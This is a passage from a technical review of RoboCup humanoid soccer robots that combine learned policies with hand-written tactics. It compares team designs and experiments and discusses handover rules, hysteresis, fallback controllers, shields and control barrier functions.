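| Mid-field | Whether the robot can kick; centre of the goal; all goalposts; sides of the field | Adjustment to the kick direction, for the walk-and-kick skill | Moving the ball towards the goal, scoring | AbstractSim: one robot alone |
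| Near-goal | The opponents' goalposts | Forward, sideways and turning speed, for the walking skill | Scoring, with shaping rewards; a penalty for moving the ball too far from the goal | SimRobot: one robot alone |
| Positioning | The strategy position; all defenders; all goalposts; sides of the field | The same three speeds, plus an option to stand | Moving to the strategy position, keeping the ball in view, avoiding opponents | AbstractSim |

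The three policies that play the ball do not receive opponents' positions. This made training easier, since the simulator did not need convincing opponents, and a wrong estimate of an opponent's position cannot directly affect the policies' output. But the policies also cannot learn to dribble to the side that a defender has left open. The mid-field policy does not receive teammates' positions either, so it cannot aim a pass at a teammate. Opponents influence a robot with the ball mainly through two pieces of hand-written code, the path planner inside the walk-and-kick skill and the rule that selects the policy.

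### The selection rule

Each robot applies the rule for itself, using its own state estimate. In the order in which Labiosa and colleagues describe them, the conditions are:

1. If an upright teammate appears to be closer to the ball, use the positioning policy.
2. If the robot is near the ball and inside the opposing goal box, use the near-goal policy.
3. If an opponent is within half a metre of the ball, use the ball-duel policy.
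4. Otherwise, use the mid-field policy.

The word "upright" matters in the first condition because humanoid robots fall often, and a robot lying beside the ball may be the closest player to it. If the rule counted that robot, its teammates would leave the ball alone until it got up. Labiosa and colleagues do not say what happens when the second and third conditions are both true, which must be common near a defended goal. They write that the near-goal policy "takes over" in the goal box, which suggests it has priority.

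Suppose a robot stands 30 centimetres from the ball in the middle of the field, no teammate is closer, and the nearest opponent is 90 centimetres from the ball. None of the first three conditions holds, so the mid-field policy acts. It might turn the kick direction 10 degrees to the left, and the walk-and-kick skill would then start moving the robot round the ball to line up the shot.

The opponent then comes within 45 centimetres of the ball. Once the state estimate includes this, the third condition is true, and the rule switches control to the ball-duel policy. That policy might output a slow forward speed, a small sideways speed and a slight turn to the right. The walking code executes these commands. The robot abandons the kick it was preparing and starts to push the ball forward. A moment later, the policy outputs new speeds based on the ball's new position. If the opponent is more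 than half a metre from the ball again, the rule returns control to the mid-field policy.

The handover changes the command from a kick direction to a speed. A kick direction sets the target for a movement that may take several seconds, and hand-built code works out the steps. A speed command applies only until the next one, so the network has to make every correction. The opponent triggers the handover, but its position is not an input to the network, so it has no direct effect on the network's output after that. The programmers decided that a robot under pressure should keep the ball at its feet instead of lining up a kick, and the network provides the skill to do so.

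The table-tennis robot, by contrast, kept each stroke until the opponent's next hit because switching mid-swing had worked poorly. A soccer robot cannot wait that long, since an opponent may take the ball while the robot lines up a kick. Switching is also easier for a policy that controls walking speeds, because it can start from almost any position near the ball.

### Two ways of commanding the robot

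Labiosa and colleagues tested whether the ball-duel and mid-field policies needed different kinds of output. In the first test, a robot started with the ball and had to take it past an opponent that ran the team's defender code with kicking disabled. An attempt failed if it took more than a minute or the robot lost control of the ball.

The real robot succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts with speed commands and in 1 of 10 with commands that specify a point to walk to. The researchers classify the mid-field policy's interface as the second type. In SimRobot, the corresponding results were 41 and 11 out of 100. Speed commands did better in both settings, so the difference on the real robot is unlikely to be due to chance.

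The second test timed the robot walking to a point four metres away. Here the result was the opposite, and the robot arrived sooner and moved more smoothly when it received a destination. With a fixed destination, B-Human's walking code can settle into a steady gait, whereas a policy that changes the requested speed at every time step keeps disturbing that gait.

The walking test is the cleaner comparison because it involves no ball or opponent. The dribbling test keeps the task and opponent the same while changing the type of command, but Labiosa and colleagues do not report whether the competing policies had the same inputs, rewards and practice. If the policies were the versions used in matches, differences in these factors could explain some of the gap. The definition of success also favours speed commands, because a robot that kicked the ball past the defender and ran after it might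 count as having lost control, even though this could be a good move in a match.

Even so, the results together support using more than one interface. A team that used only speed commands would lose time whenever the ball was far away, and a team that used only destinations would rarely dribble past a defender. A team with a single interface would have to improve the underlying skill instead, for example by building a walk that copes better with changing speed commands.

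### Removing one policy at a time

The policy-removal experiment tested whether the full set of policies worked better than any three of them. One real robot started with the ball and had a minute to score against a defender and a goalkeeper, neither of which could kick. Letting the ball go out of play counted as a failure. The team ran ten attempts with the full set and ten with each of three reduced sets, each missing a different policy.

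| Policies available | Goals in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| Full set | 6 |
| Without mid-field | 0 |
| Without near-goal | 4 |
| Without ball duel | 3 |

Removing the mid-field policy had by far the clearest effect, and with ten attempts per version, it caused the only drop that chance cannot easily explain. The drop also fits what the team already knew about the ball-duel policy, which walked slowly when away from the ball and kicked imprecisely. Given the one-minute limit, slow play alone may explain why the robot never scored. Labiosa and colleagues do not report how many failures were timeouts and how many were balls out of play, so it is hard to tell whether the robot could have scored with more time.

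The experiment measures how much each policy adds when the others are present. The result depends on which policy takes over when one is removed, since something still has to control the robot. The mid-field policy is the default, so removing it probably forced another policy to act in many situations it wasn't designed for. The score of zero therefore doesn't mean that the mid-field policy alone accounts for the team's attacking play. With that policy in place but without the ball-duel or near-goal policy, the team scored only three or four goals.

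The test could not measure the positioning policy, because that policy acts only when a teammate is closer to the ball and the attacker had no teammates. The policy's value in a match, where most of a team's robots are away from the ball at any moment, remains unmeasured.

Two further comparisons would have shown more about the value of learning. One is a match or scoring test against the same robots running B-Human's original hand-written behaviour, which was already in the code the team had borrowed. Without it, it is unclear how many of the six goals a conventional program would also have scored. The other is a comparison with a single learned policy given the same total amount of practice. The removal test compares the full set of specialists with an incomplete set, which is easier to beat than a policy trained from the start to do the whole job.

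### Repairs between matches

Labiosa and colleagues argue that dividing behaviour into separate policies lets a team improve it during a tournament. Their main example is the near-goal policy. After it performed well, they enlarged the region in which the rule selects it by changing one condition of the rule, without any new training.

With a single network, the team would have had to change the reward or the practice situations, retrain, and retest everything before the next match. In the divided system, an engineer knows that the robot behaves as before outside the enlarged region.

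However, enlarging the region only works up to a point. The near-goal policy was trained close to the goal, and its inputs do not include the sides of the field or any other robot. The farther from the goal it acts, the less the situation resembles its training. At some distance, the mid-field policy must be the better choice because it has a stronger kick and a path planner. Engineers can move this boundary by changing the rule, but they have to find the right place for it by watching matches or running tests.

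The evidence that such repairs improved results is weak. The team beat one opponent 2–1 in its first match and 8–0 in its last, and the researchers credit the system's adaptability. But enlarging the near-goal region is only one possible cause. The team could also update policies and add new ones between matches, and the condition of the opponent's robots or software may have changed by the end of the week. Nobody tested the old and new regions against the same defender. The example is good evidence only that a team can make this kind of repair quickly.

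Replacing a whole policy is also technically simple. WisTex United's *AbstractSim* documentation describes a script that converts a trained network into a file, which a programmer copies into a folder of the robot's software. The new policy has to accept the same inputs and produce the same outputs as the old one, so the surrounding code can stay as it is. Most of the work is training the network and testing whether it behaves well on a real robot.

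The team later became more cautious about making changes at the venue. In their 2026 team paper, Labiosa and colleagues write that too little testing on real robots had forced them to make large adjustments between and sometimes during games at earlier competitions, which hurt their performance. A system that is easy to repair is useful at a tournament, but earlier testing would have made some of these repairs unnecessary. The team now checks new code in three stages before a match. A first run in simulation finds basic faults, such as code that does not compile. A second tests one robot's behaviour without the slow vision and localisation code, and a third covers particular scenes, such as play near the goal. The team also tests new policies on real robots early.

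### What remained hand-written

The team decided by hand which situations needed their own policy, what each policy should practise and when to switch between policies. Labiosa and colleagues call this effective but acknowledge that it may leave room for improvement. A learned selector could find better boundaries than the half-metre limit, such as one that depends on how fast the opponent is approaching. But the selector would be harder to adjust between matches, so the team would lose some of the benefit of dividing the behaviour.

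A hand-made division covers only the situations that its designers thought of. For example, none of the four policies is designed to search for a lost ball. The 2026 team paper lists ball search, play near the goal and changes in visual conditions among the situations that look like rare exceptions but can lose a team many chances to score.

Labiosa and colleagues also wrote the goalkeeper by hand because they considered its job relatively simple to program. The BadgerBots' 2023 release had included a learned goalkeeper, and a co-author's project page, *RoboCup Standard Platform League*, describes training another for the joint team, with the ball starting from random positions to vary the practice. Labiosa and colleagues do not report how a learned goalkeeper compared with the hand-written one. Their choice still fits a hybrid design, which uses learning only in the modules where it helps.

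The system also had no learned teamwork. Programmers chose the supporting positions, and each robot selected its policy regardless of what its teammates had selected, so roles could change rapidly. Labiosa and colleagues proposed coordinating roles through communication and a bidding system, and training several robots together to produce more complex team play.

### The two universities in 2025 and 2026

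For 2025, WisTex United mainly added "improvements in learned cooperation" and kept B-Human's 2023 perception, localisation, movement and communication code largely unchanged, as Labiosa explains in *BHumanCode Usage WisTex United*. The team moved up to the Champions Cup and finished third, so learned decisions were by then competitive among the league's stronger teams.

WisTex United was still far behind the best team, B-Human. According to RoboCup's statistics for the 2025 tournament, each team played nine games. WisTex United scored 20 goals and received 9.1 penalties per game, while B-Human scored 60 goals and received 2.3 penalties per game. WisTex United's robots left the field 33 times, compared with 3 times for B-Human's. A robot can leave the field because it made a poor decision or because it wrongly estimated its own position. B-Human's current software also differed from the 2023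 version that WisTex United had adapted, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the learned behaviour.

The universities entered separate teams in 2026, when the league changed robots. Wisconsin applied for the Middle Division as Badger Bots, with the Booster K1. Badger Bots' *Software Survey 2026* (2026) describes a plan to keep learned policies that output walking commands and combine them with behaviour trees, which are hand-written trees of conditions and actions that the robot re-evaluates continuously. The team planned to train these decision policies through self-play and to use a learned walking policy as well, so one learned policy would send commands to another. Only the localisation module would still come from B-Human, and vision would come from Booster's demonstration software.

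UT Austin chose the reverse arrangement for its larger Booster T1 robots. In *UT Austin Villa 2026 Large Robot Division Extended Abstract*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which behaviour trees make the high-level decisions and the team's own learned policies control walking and kicking. UT Austin Villa reports that it reached the semi-finals and came fourth out of 22 in the Large Division. The change of robot plausibly explains why the team applied learning to skills instead of decisions. WisTex United could borrow B-Human's skills for the NAO, so decisions were the obvious place to try something new, but the T1 had no comparable stock of skills from earlier champions.

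## Learned movement beneath hand-written tactics

Tsinghua Hephaestus, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, combined learned movement with hand-written tactics on the Booster T1 before UT Austin did, and won RoboCup's adult-size humanoid competition with that robot in 2025. Its attacker used one learned policy to search for the ball, walk up to it and kick it, while a hand-written behaviour tree selected the attacker and controlled when the policy ran. B-Human also combined learned movement with programmed tactics in 2026, but it trained separate policies for walking and kicking. Learned movement is not essential for winning, since ARTEMIS, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), won the adult-size competition in 2024 without using it to walk or kick.

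### One policy from search to kick

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, describe the Tsinghua policy. The T1 is about 1.2 metres tall and weighs 30 kg. Fifty times a second, the policy receives:

- the direction of gravity, the robot's rotation rate, the position and speed of its joints, and the policy's own previous output
- the ball's position, with a flag for whether the camera currently detects it
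- the position and direction of the goal

It also receives the readings from the previous second, which a small network compresses into 64 numbers. The policy outputs target angles for the joints, including the head joints, and a conventional controller drives the motors towards them. The policy therefore combines the functions of a path planner, a walking engine, a kicking skill and a head controller. A separate localisation module supplies the goal's position, but the ball's position comes straight from the detector, without the usual filter. The policy has no information about teammates or opponents.

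The team trained the policy with PPO on 16,384 simulated robots in parallel, which took about a day on eight GPUs. Each attempt lasted up to a minute. The simulator sometimes pushed the robot or moved the ball to imitate interference from opponents and referees.

Besides the reward for scoring a goal, the robot received shaping rewards for getting closer to the ball and for moving the ball closer to the goal. These rewards depended on the change in distance, so the robot lost about as much by moving away as it gained by moving back, and it could not build up reward by going back and forth.

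PPO's advantage compares an action with the policy's average, which a second network, the critic, estimates during training. Goals produce large, irregular rewards, and the resulting noise made learning worse when one critic handled every reward. The team therefore gave each group of rewards its own critic.

| Critic | Weight | Rewards it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 2 | Scoring, approaching the ball, moving the ball towards the goal |
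| Auxiliary | 1 | Human-like movement, staying upright, facing the ball, kicking with the side of the foot; penalties for falls, collisions and abrupt joint commands |

The training code scales the two advantages, Â_goal and Â_aux, separately so that neither dominates just because its rewards are larger. PPO then updates the policy with the combined advantage Â = 2Â_goal + Â_aux.

The reward for human-like movement comes from adversarial motion priors. The researchers took 76 seconds of human walking from an existing collection, recorded another 30 seconds of people kicking with the inside of the foot, and converted both to the robot's proportions. A discriminator network learned to distinguish these movements from the robot's own, and the policy earned more reward the closer its movements came to the recordings. The discriminator processes only pairs of consecutive moments, so the robot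 does not have to follow any recording from start to finish and can take as many steps as necessary before it kicks.

Without the motion prior, the policy kicked with aggressive movements and rapid foot contacts that earned high rewards in simulation but were physically implausible. With the prior, it still learned a kick that none of the recordings showed. When the goal was behind it, the robot pivoted on one foot and hooked the ball sideways with the other. The policy also shortened its gait cycle from about 0.7–0.8 seconds far from the ball to 0.3–0.4 seconds close to it, which allowed finer adjustments before a kick. Training also penalised the policy for reacting differently to mirror-image situations. Without this penalty, the robot relied mostly on one foot and walked round the ball to use it.

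### Kick success and speed

To measure kick success, the team started the robot at the centre of a 14 by 9 metre field and placed the ball in different regions. An attempt succeeded if the ball went into the goal, even after several kicks, and failed if the robot fell or the ball went out. In simulation, about 90% of attempts succeeded when the ball started near the goal, and fewer did when it started farther away or at a sharp angle. From the back of the field, a kick more than 10 degrees off target missed. The policy also did worse when the ball lay directly between the robot and the goal, because it had trouble selecting a kicking foot.

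The real robot scored in about 80–90% of attempts from positions in the front half and 60–70% from harder positions in the back half, and it never fell. Each position had only ten attempts, and nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 56% to nearly 100%. The close match between robot and simulation is therefore better supported for the overall pattern than for any one position. The ball was stationary in these tests. With a rolling ball, the success rate in simulation stayed above 50% only at speeds below half a metre per second.

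Researchers at UT Austin trained a kick for the same type of robot. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (Xu, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports an average success rate of 66.7% over five arrangements of ball and goal. That is lower than Tsinghua's rate, but the arrangements were different, so it does not show that the kick was worse.

Wang and colleagues also compared how quickly their learned policy kicked the ball with the time taken by a hand-written strategy from the runner-up in the RoboCup Humanoid League. The hand-written strategy used a behaviour tree to send speed commands to the robot's built-in walk. The robot started 1.5 metres from the ball at various angles, with five tests per direction. The hand-written strategy took about 2 seconds to kick when the robot faced the goal and about 5 seconds when the goal was behind it. The learned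 policy took about 1.5 seconds from every direction.

The difference is large, but the comparison changes both the decision logic and the movement. The built-in walk turned at up to about 2 radians per second and the learned policy at 3 to 4, so half a turn at top speed takes about 1.6 seconds with the former and 0.8 to 1 second with the latter. Turning speed alone would then explain less than a second of the 3.5-second gap. Much of the rest probably comes from the small adjustments that the hand-written strategy made around the ball, which could have been caused by the behaviour tree, an imprecise walk or both. Running the same behaviour tree on a learned walk would have helped to separate these causes. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem in table tennis by giving both sides the same frozen controller.

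Part of the gain may also come from the learned policy turning the last step of its approach into the kick, whereas the hand-written strategy lines the robot up first. The timing test did not measure accuracy, and Wang and colleagues do not report how often the hand-written strategy scored.

### Separate policies for walking and kicking

B-Human had less than six months to work with its new robots before the 2026 competition. Hasselbring and colleagues kept most of the state estimation from the NAO, changing little more than a few parameters for the new sizes and speeds, but had to rebuild ball and robot detection and all the movement. For the movement, the team adapted Booster Gym, an existing training program for Booster's robots, and built a separate learning environment for the kick (Röfer, Laue and colleagues, 2026).

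Reichenberg and Frese present the kicking method in *A Modular Ball Kicking Behavior with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and B-Human's *RL Walking and Kicking* documents the software. Separate policies control walking and kicking. The walking policy receives readings from the last 200 milliseconds, while the kicking policy uses only current ones. A hand-written module, the walking engine, decides which policy runs. The active policy produces new joint targets every 20 milliseconds. The motion code sends commands 500 times a second, so it sends each set of targets ten times.

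B-Human had intended to retrain the walking policy to play the ball as well, so the policy has many inputs that now receive only dummy values. This retraining would have made the team's design more like Tsinghua's.

Connecting a learned walk to an older stack also took work. Earlier B-Human documentation lists an unsolved mismatch between the existing motion framework, which calculated in whole steps, and the network, which needed a walking speed every 20 milliseconds. A team that borrows or trains a new walk may have to rewrite the code that sends it commands, even if the tactics stay the same.

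The finished walk reaches 2 metres per second. Hasselbring and colleagues attribute the team's success in 2026 to the advanced team play that B-Human had already developed for the NAO and to the new walk and kick, which "made the existing software effective". The explanation is plausible, since even a good passing plan fails if a robot arrives late or kicks in the wrong direction.

But the results do not show how much of the success came from learning. Reichenberg and Röfer (2026), in *Dueling Behavior Leveraging Advanced Motion Control for the NAO Robot*, report that B-Human won every Standard Platform League game for five years before it switched to learned movement, with an average score of 8.11 to 0.05, and credit the way its robots fought for the ball. B-Human was therefore dominant with and without learned movement, on two different robots. A direct test would be a match between two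 teams with the same tactics, one using the learned skills and the other using the K1's built-in walk, but B-Human has not published one.

### ARTEMIS, a champion without learned movement

By contrast, ARTEMIS's designers solved many of the same problems by calculation. *A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot whose only learned component is an object detector trained on labelled images, so ARTEMIS is not a hybrid.

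The detector finds landmarks such as goalposts and line crossings. Each pair of landmarks suggests several places where the robot might be standing. Most of these are wrong and scattered over the field, but the correct ones cluster together, so the software averages the cluster near its previous estimate. In a test against motion capture, the estimated position was off by about 17 centimetres on average.

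A planner draws a route around the other robots and penalizes turns, because sharp corners slow a large humanoid down. A model predictive controller follows the route by repeatedly computing the best short sequence of speeds, with penalties for straying from the route or entering a zone around an obstacle. Lower-level code chooses where to place each foot and calculates the joint torques that keep the robot balanced, updating them up to 1,000 times a second. A behaviour tree combined with a state machine handles the tactics.

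ARTEMIS kicks in the middle of an ordinary step. In normal walking, a smooth curve carries the swinging foot from one foothold to the next. To kick, the software changes the middle of that curve so that

p_foot(t_m) = p*,

where t_m is the midpoint of the swing and p* is the point where the foot should strike. The software calculates p* when the foot leaves the ground, using the latest position of the ball and the required kick power. The foot reaches the ball at about 3.2 metres per second, and the robot keeps walking.

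The UCLA team tested 50 kicks from several places on the field. Of these, 46 started within 15 degrees of the intended direction and 42 went into the goal. That is similar to the Tsinghua policy's success rate in the front half, although the two teams used different robots and ball positions.

In Tsinghua's timing test, the learned policy was faster than the runner-up's hand-written strategy, probably because it merged the kick into a step. ARTEMIS does this without learning, so the runner-up's strategy was not the best that hand-built control can do. The Tsinghua policy still has an advantage when conditions change late, because it can adjust the foot 50 times a second until contact, whereas ARTEMIS computes its strike point at the start of a 0.4-second swing. Nobody has timed ARTEMIS from the same range of starting angles.

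ARTEMIS also depended on a body that its software team helped design. More than 60% of each leg's mass sits near the hip, so the foot can accelerate quickly. The team also built an attachment to make contact with the ball more predictable. A team that buys a finished robot has fewer such options, so learning is more attractive to it.

### What the tactics can request

The three designs also differ in which actions the hand-written tactics can command. Tsinghua's policy has one purpose, getting the ball into the goal. It has no input for kick strength, so a programmer cannot request a gentle pass. Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua acknowledge that the policy does not dribble, trap or pass, and cannot judge when to keep the ball instead of kicking it. In matches, the behaviour tree had to use a separate walking controller for passing and positioning.

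B-Human's kicking policy can kick at several strengths, so the tactics written for the NAO could still choose between dribbling, passing and shooting. Engineers can also retrain the kick without changing the walk, but they have to make sure the walk brings the robot to a position from which the kick works. Tsinghua's single policy learns the transition from walking to kicking.

In ARTEMIS, a programmer can change the kick's power or the size of the zone around an opponent by editing a number, without any training. But the robot has only the movements that people have derived for it, and each one requires an accurate model of its body. Tsinghua's robot learned its sideways hook kick in training, so nobody had to derive it.

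Wang and colleagues at UCLA argue that policies for isolated soccer skills have to be part of larger hand-engineered stacks, because they do not account for teammates, opponents or obstacles. Tsinghua's use of its own policy supports this, since the policy controls one robot's movement during the most demanding seconds of play and programmed rules cover the rest of the match.

### One network or a library of skills

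A robot that also traps, dribbles and passes needs more skills than Tsinghua's policy has. Engineers can train a separate network for each skill, as B-Human did for walking and kicking, or put several skills into one network. Separate networks are easier to train. *Reinforcement Learning Enabled Adaptive Multi-Task Control for Bipedal Soccer Robots* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses one network to find and kick the ball and another to stand up. Both networks make corrections to a fixed stepping rhythm, and a rule based on the robot's posture chooses between them. In simulation the robot got up in 0.715 seconds on average, but the team has not yet tried the system on a physical robot.

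The number of switches grows with the number of skills. Two papers from September 2026 therefore combine several ball skills in one network, with rather different results.

*SkillX* (Ye, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) trains a single policy to trap, dribble and shoot. A command selects the skill and shifts gradually from one skill to the next during a switch. Each skill has its own motion prior and critic, used only in training, so that the style and rewards of a shot don't interfere with those of a dribble.

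The hardest simulated task was to trap the ball, dribble it through three points and shoot. SkillX completed it in 81.7% of 1,000 attempts. A policy with one shared motion prior managed 27.4%, and the best of the other methods 45.6%. The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Success on the hardest task |
|---|---|
| Full system | 81.7% |
| One motion prior for all skills | 79.3% |
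| One critic for all skills | 65.0% |
| No gradual move from long to short commands in training | 30.4% |
| Past readings passed on without an encoder | 20.0% |

Separate motion priors, one of the paper's main ideas, made little difference on this task, though they added 8.5 percentage points on a shorter one. Practice at switching and good processing of past readings mattered far more. This suggests that a single network fails at long sequences mainly because it handles transitions and ball motion badly, and less because the styles of movement conflict.

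On a real Noetix E1 humanoid, SkillX succeeded in 8 of 10 dribbles, 8 of 10 shots and 6 of 10 attempts to dribble and then shoot. The policy with the shared motion prior succeeded once in each of the first two tasks and never in the combined one. A motion-capture system supplied the positions in these trials.

In *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer*, Syarubany, Jang and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a South Korean university, first trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk in any direction without a ball. They then trained seven specialist policies from this base, each with a different kick copied from a video of a person. Every kick starts from walking and returns to it, so seven kicks need 14 transitions, whereas switching directly from each kick to every other would need 42.

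Finally, the team merged the specialists into one network, which learned to imitate whichever specialist was responsible for the current situation. Walking was almost unchanged, but kicking became much less accurate. In simulation, the specialists sent the ball within half a metre of a target five metres away in 33.2% of attempts on average, compared with 15.4% for the merged network. The loss grew with the number of kicks in the library, from 5.9 percentage points with two to 10.7 with four and about 18 with six or seven.

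With the merged network, the robot fell in fewer than 1% of attempts and touched the ball in 96.7%, but it aimed badly. Some of the error was a constant offset for each kick, and correcting for it raised success by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8. However, the offset changed between saved versions of the network, so engineers would have to measure it again after further training. Accuracy also fell when the robot entered a kick at speed. At full walking speed, success dropped from 17.0% to 11.9%, although the robot almost always stayed upright.

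The physical robot hit the target in 15 of 32 forward kicks, 16 of 30 sideways kicks and 6 of 30 backward kicks, with the same angular tolerance but much shorter shots. These rates are higher than the simulated average, possibly because the simulated figures are medians over many saved versions, which varied widely, from 3.6% to 45.2% for one kick.

Neither paper shows that one network is better than a library of separate ones. SkillX outperformed other ways of training a single network, but Ye and colleagues did not test it against separate specialists with a selector. Syarubany and colleagues found that their specialists were more accurate than the merged network, but they did not test switching between specialists in play. They merged the seven kicks only once, so they cannot tell whether the loss of accuracy comes from the network's size or from a fixable fault in the merging. SkillX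 trained its skills together from the start, which may work better than merging them afterwards, but the two papers' robots, skills and measures of success differ too much to be sure.

Research on humanoid soccer is moving towards a single network that performs every skill at run time, with a separate training signal for each skill. Separate policies are still safer for a competition team when accuracy matters. Either way, something outside the network has to choose the skill. In SkillX, a fixed schedule chose it in simulation and a person chose it on the real robot.

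## When the learned component acts and what can override it

In a match, Tsinghua's kicking policy takes over from a separate walking controller and later hands control back. Every hybrid needs rules for such handovers, and poor rules can make a robot fail even when its learned and hand-written parts work well on their own. Engineers can also add code that changes or replaces the policy's output while the policy is running.

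### Start and stop conditions

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced the usual notation for these handovers, in which an option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. I is the initiation set, the states where the option may start. π is the policy that chooses actions while the option runs, and β gives the probability that the option stops in each state. The policy may be learned or hand-written, so the notation covers every skill on a hybrid robot.

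An option's initiation set I and termination condition β limit the situations that its policy has to handle. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a robot docking with its battery charger. The docking policy only has to work when the charger is in sight, provided the option stops as soon as the charger disappears from view. In general, an option should be able to start in any state where it might continue.

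In matches, the policy developed by Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua starts only when the robot is the team's main attacker, the ball is within a set distance, and the space ahead is clear enough to avoid an illegal collision. The policy then runs until the ball leaves a set range or a time limit expires. The time limit makes this a semi-Markov option, meaning that the decision to stop can depend on what has happened since the option started as well as on the current state.

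The team gives no values for the two distances or the time limit. It also lists no exit for when an opponent steps into the clear space after the policy has started. The option can therefore continue in a state where it could not have started, which breaks the general requirement. The policy cannot compensate, because it has no input for other robots. Random pushes during training may have taught the robot to stay upright after a collision, but not to avoid one. The behaviour tree could check the space continuously, but it might then stop a kick for a passing opponent while the robot is standing on one leg.

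Wang and colleagues at UCLA report that ARTEMIS, the hand-built champion of 2024, prepares a kick only if it has a fresh measurement of the ball, the ball is in the kicking zone, and the robot is neither regaining its balance nor walking backwards at more than 0.1 metres per second. Once the kicking foot leaves the ground, the kick continues until that foot lands. The robot must then complete at least three footfalls before it can kick again.

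### States the policy never met in training

A start condition that checks only the ball can activate a policy while the robot's body is in an unfamiliar state. This is why the table-tennis robot performed poorly when it changed skills mid-swing, and it may also explain why the KAIST humanoid's kicks became less accurate when it started them at full walking speed.

In the simulated soccer robot of Zhang and colleagues, a recovery network takes control when the torso tilts by more than 25 degrees or sinks below a set height, and a kicking network has control otherwise. Because of these thresholds, a robot that is getting up and still leaning by 24 degrees may already be under the control of the kicking network. The software blends the joint commands during a switch to avoid a sudden jump, but the new network still has to start from the robot's current posture and speed.

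Handovers are harder for policies with a memory. Just after the Tsinghua policy takes over, the past readings it receives come from the movements of the walking controller, which was not part of the policy's training. Engineers have to decide what to put in the memory at that point.

Designers can let the policy start only from states like those it saw in training, or train it on a wider range of starting states. The Tsinghua team started its simulated robots in postures drawn at random from the human recordings. The team did this to stabilise early training, but the random postures also gave the policy practice at starting in mid-stride. A more direct method is to run the real walking controller in the simulator and hand over to the policy under the same conditions as in a match.

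### Rapid switching

Handovers can also happen too often. In an invented example, a robot uses a kicking policy when the ball is less than 0.5 m away and a walking controller otherwise. (WisTex United's half-metre rule for opponents has the same form.) The robot estimates the distance 30 times a second, with independent errors of standard deviation 0.15 m.

When the ball is exactly 0.5 m away, each estimate is equally likely to be above or below the threshold. Consecutive estimates fall on opposite sides half the time, so the robot switches controllers about 15 times a second. That would be about five switches in each of the short gait cycles that the Tsinghua robot uses near the ball.

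The usual remedy is hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for entering and leaving a mode. With a margin of 0.2 m each way, the policy starts when the estimate falls below 0.3 m and stops when it rises above 0.7 m. For a ball at 0.5 m, a switch now requires an error of more than 0.2 m in a particular direction. Such an error exceeds 1.33 standard deviations and has a probability of about 0.09 per estimate, so the robot switches about 2.7 times a second.

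This is still too often for a walking robot. Engineers can also filter the estimates, by averaging them or waiting until several in a row agree. Zhang and colleagues, for example, require three consecutive readings at 100 readings a second. Engineers can also set a minimum dwell time, which blocks further switches for a set period after each switch. The table shows what each method would do in the invented example.

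| Rule | Switches with the ball at 0.5 m | Delay it adds |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 15 a second | None |
| Hysteresis of 0.2 m each way | 2.7 a second | Time to cover another 0.2 m: 0.4 s at 0.5 m/s |
| One threshold, separate averages of four estimates | 3.8 a second | 0.05 to 0.18 s |
| One threshold, three estimates in a row | 2.1 a second | At least 0.07 s |
| One threshold, dwell time of 0.5 s | 1.9 a second | Up to 0.5 s after each switch |
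| Hysteresis and averages of four | One every 35 seconds | Both delays |
| Hysteresis and three in a row | One every 48 seconds | Both delays |

Averaging measurements does little by itself. When the ball is exactly on the threshold, even a precise average is above it half the time, so the robot switches less often only because it makes fewer decisions. Averaging is far more effective with hysteresis, because an error must then reach a fixed size to cause a switch, and averaging makes large errors rare.

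Of the methods here, only a dwell time limits the switching rate however bad the noise is. But it also keeps the robot in the wrong mode after a mistaken switch, and a ball rolling at 2 metres per second travels a metre during a half-second dwell.

The invented noise is, if anything, too low. The Tsinghua team modelled the error in the ball's position with a standard deviation of 0.149 m plus 12.4% of the distance, which gives 0.21 m for a ball half a metre away. Its measurements also arrived 116 milliseconds late on average, and any filtering adds to that delay. Real errors are rarely independent, however. If consecutive images produce similar errors, the robot switches less often, but averaging also removes less of the noise. A constant error causes no extra switching, but it puts the threshold in the wrong place.

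### Limits, fallback controllers and shields

Once a policy is running, the simplest override is a limit on its output, such as the clipping that Labiosa and colleagues apply to the kick direction. Clipping prevents extreme commands, but a fixed limit does not adjust to the robot's surroundings. For example, a walking speed of 0.5 metres per second that is harmless in open space may cause a collision next to an opponent.

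A fallback controller takes over completely. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could use a complex controller without proving it correct. Simplex adds a simple, well-understood controller and a monitor that selects which controller is active. The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still bring the system back to safety, which may be well before anything has visibly gone wrong.

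A safe fallback is hard to find for a humanoid, because a robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over. Tsinghua's walking controller takes over when the ball is out of range or time is up, whether or not the robot is in danger, so it is not a fallback in the Simplex sense.

A shield checks each action the policy proposes. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes two versions. A least-restrictive filter learns a value Q(z, a), the smallest safety margin the robot will reach if it takes action a in state z and then acts as safely as possible. The robot executes the policy's action if its Q is above a threshold, and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q. Model-predictive shielding uses a model to simulate the policy's next few actions and switches to a prepared backup plan if a failure looks too likely.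 It cannot detect dangers beyond the simulated period.

Both versions replace the policy's action outright, so the robot's movement can change abruptly. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, distinguish replacement from masking and projection. Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses one. Projection changes the proposed action to the nearest safe one, which keeps interventions small.

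### The barrier condition

Control barrier functions are among the most common ways to do projection. An engineer defines a function h of the state that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The condition is

ḣ + αh ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant that sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. If h starts at or above zero and the condition always holds, h never becomes negative. At each step, the safety filter looks for the command u closest to the policy's command:

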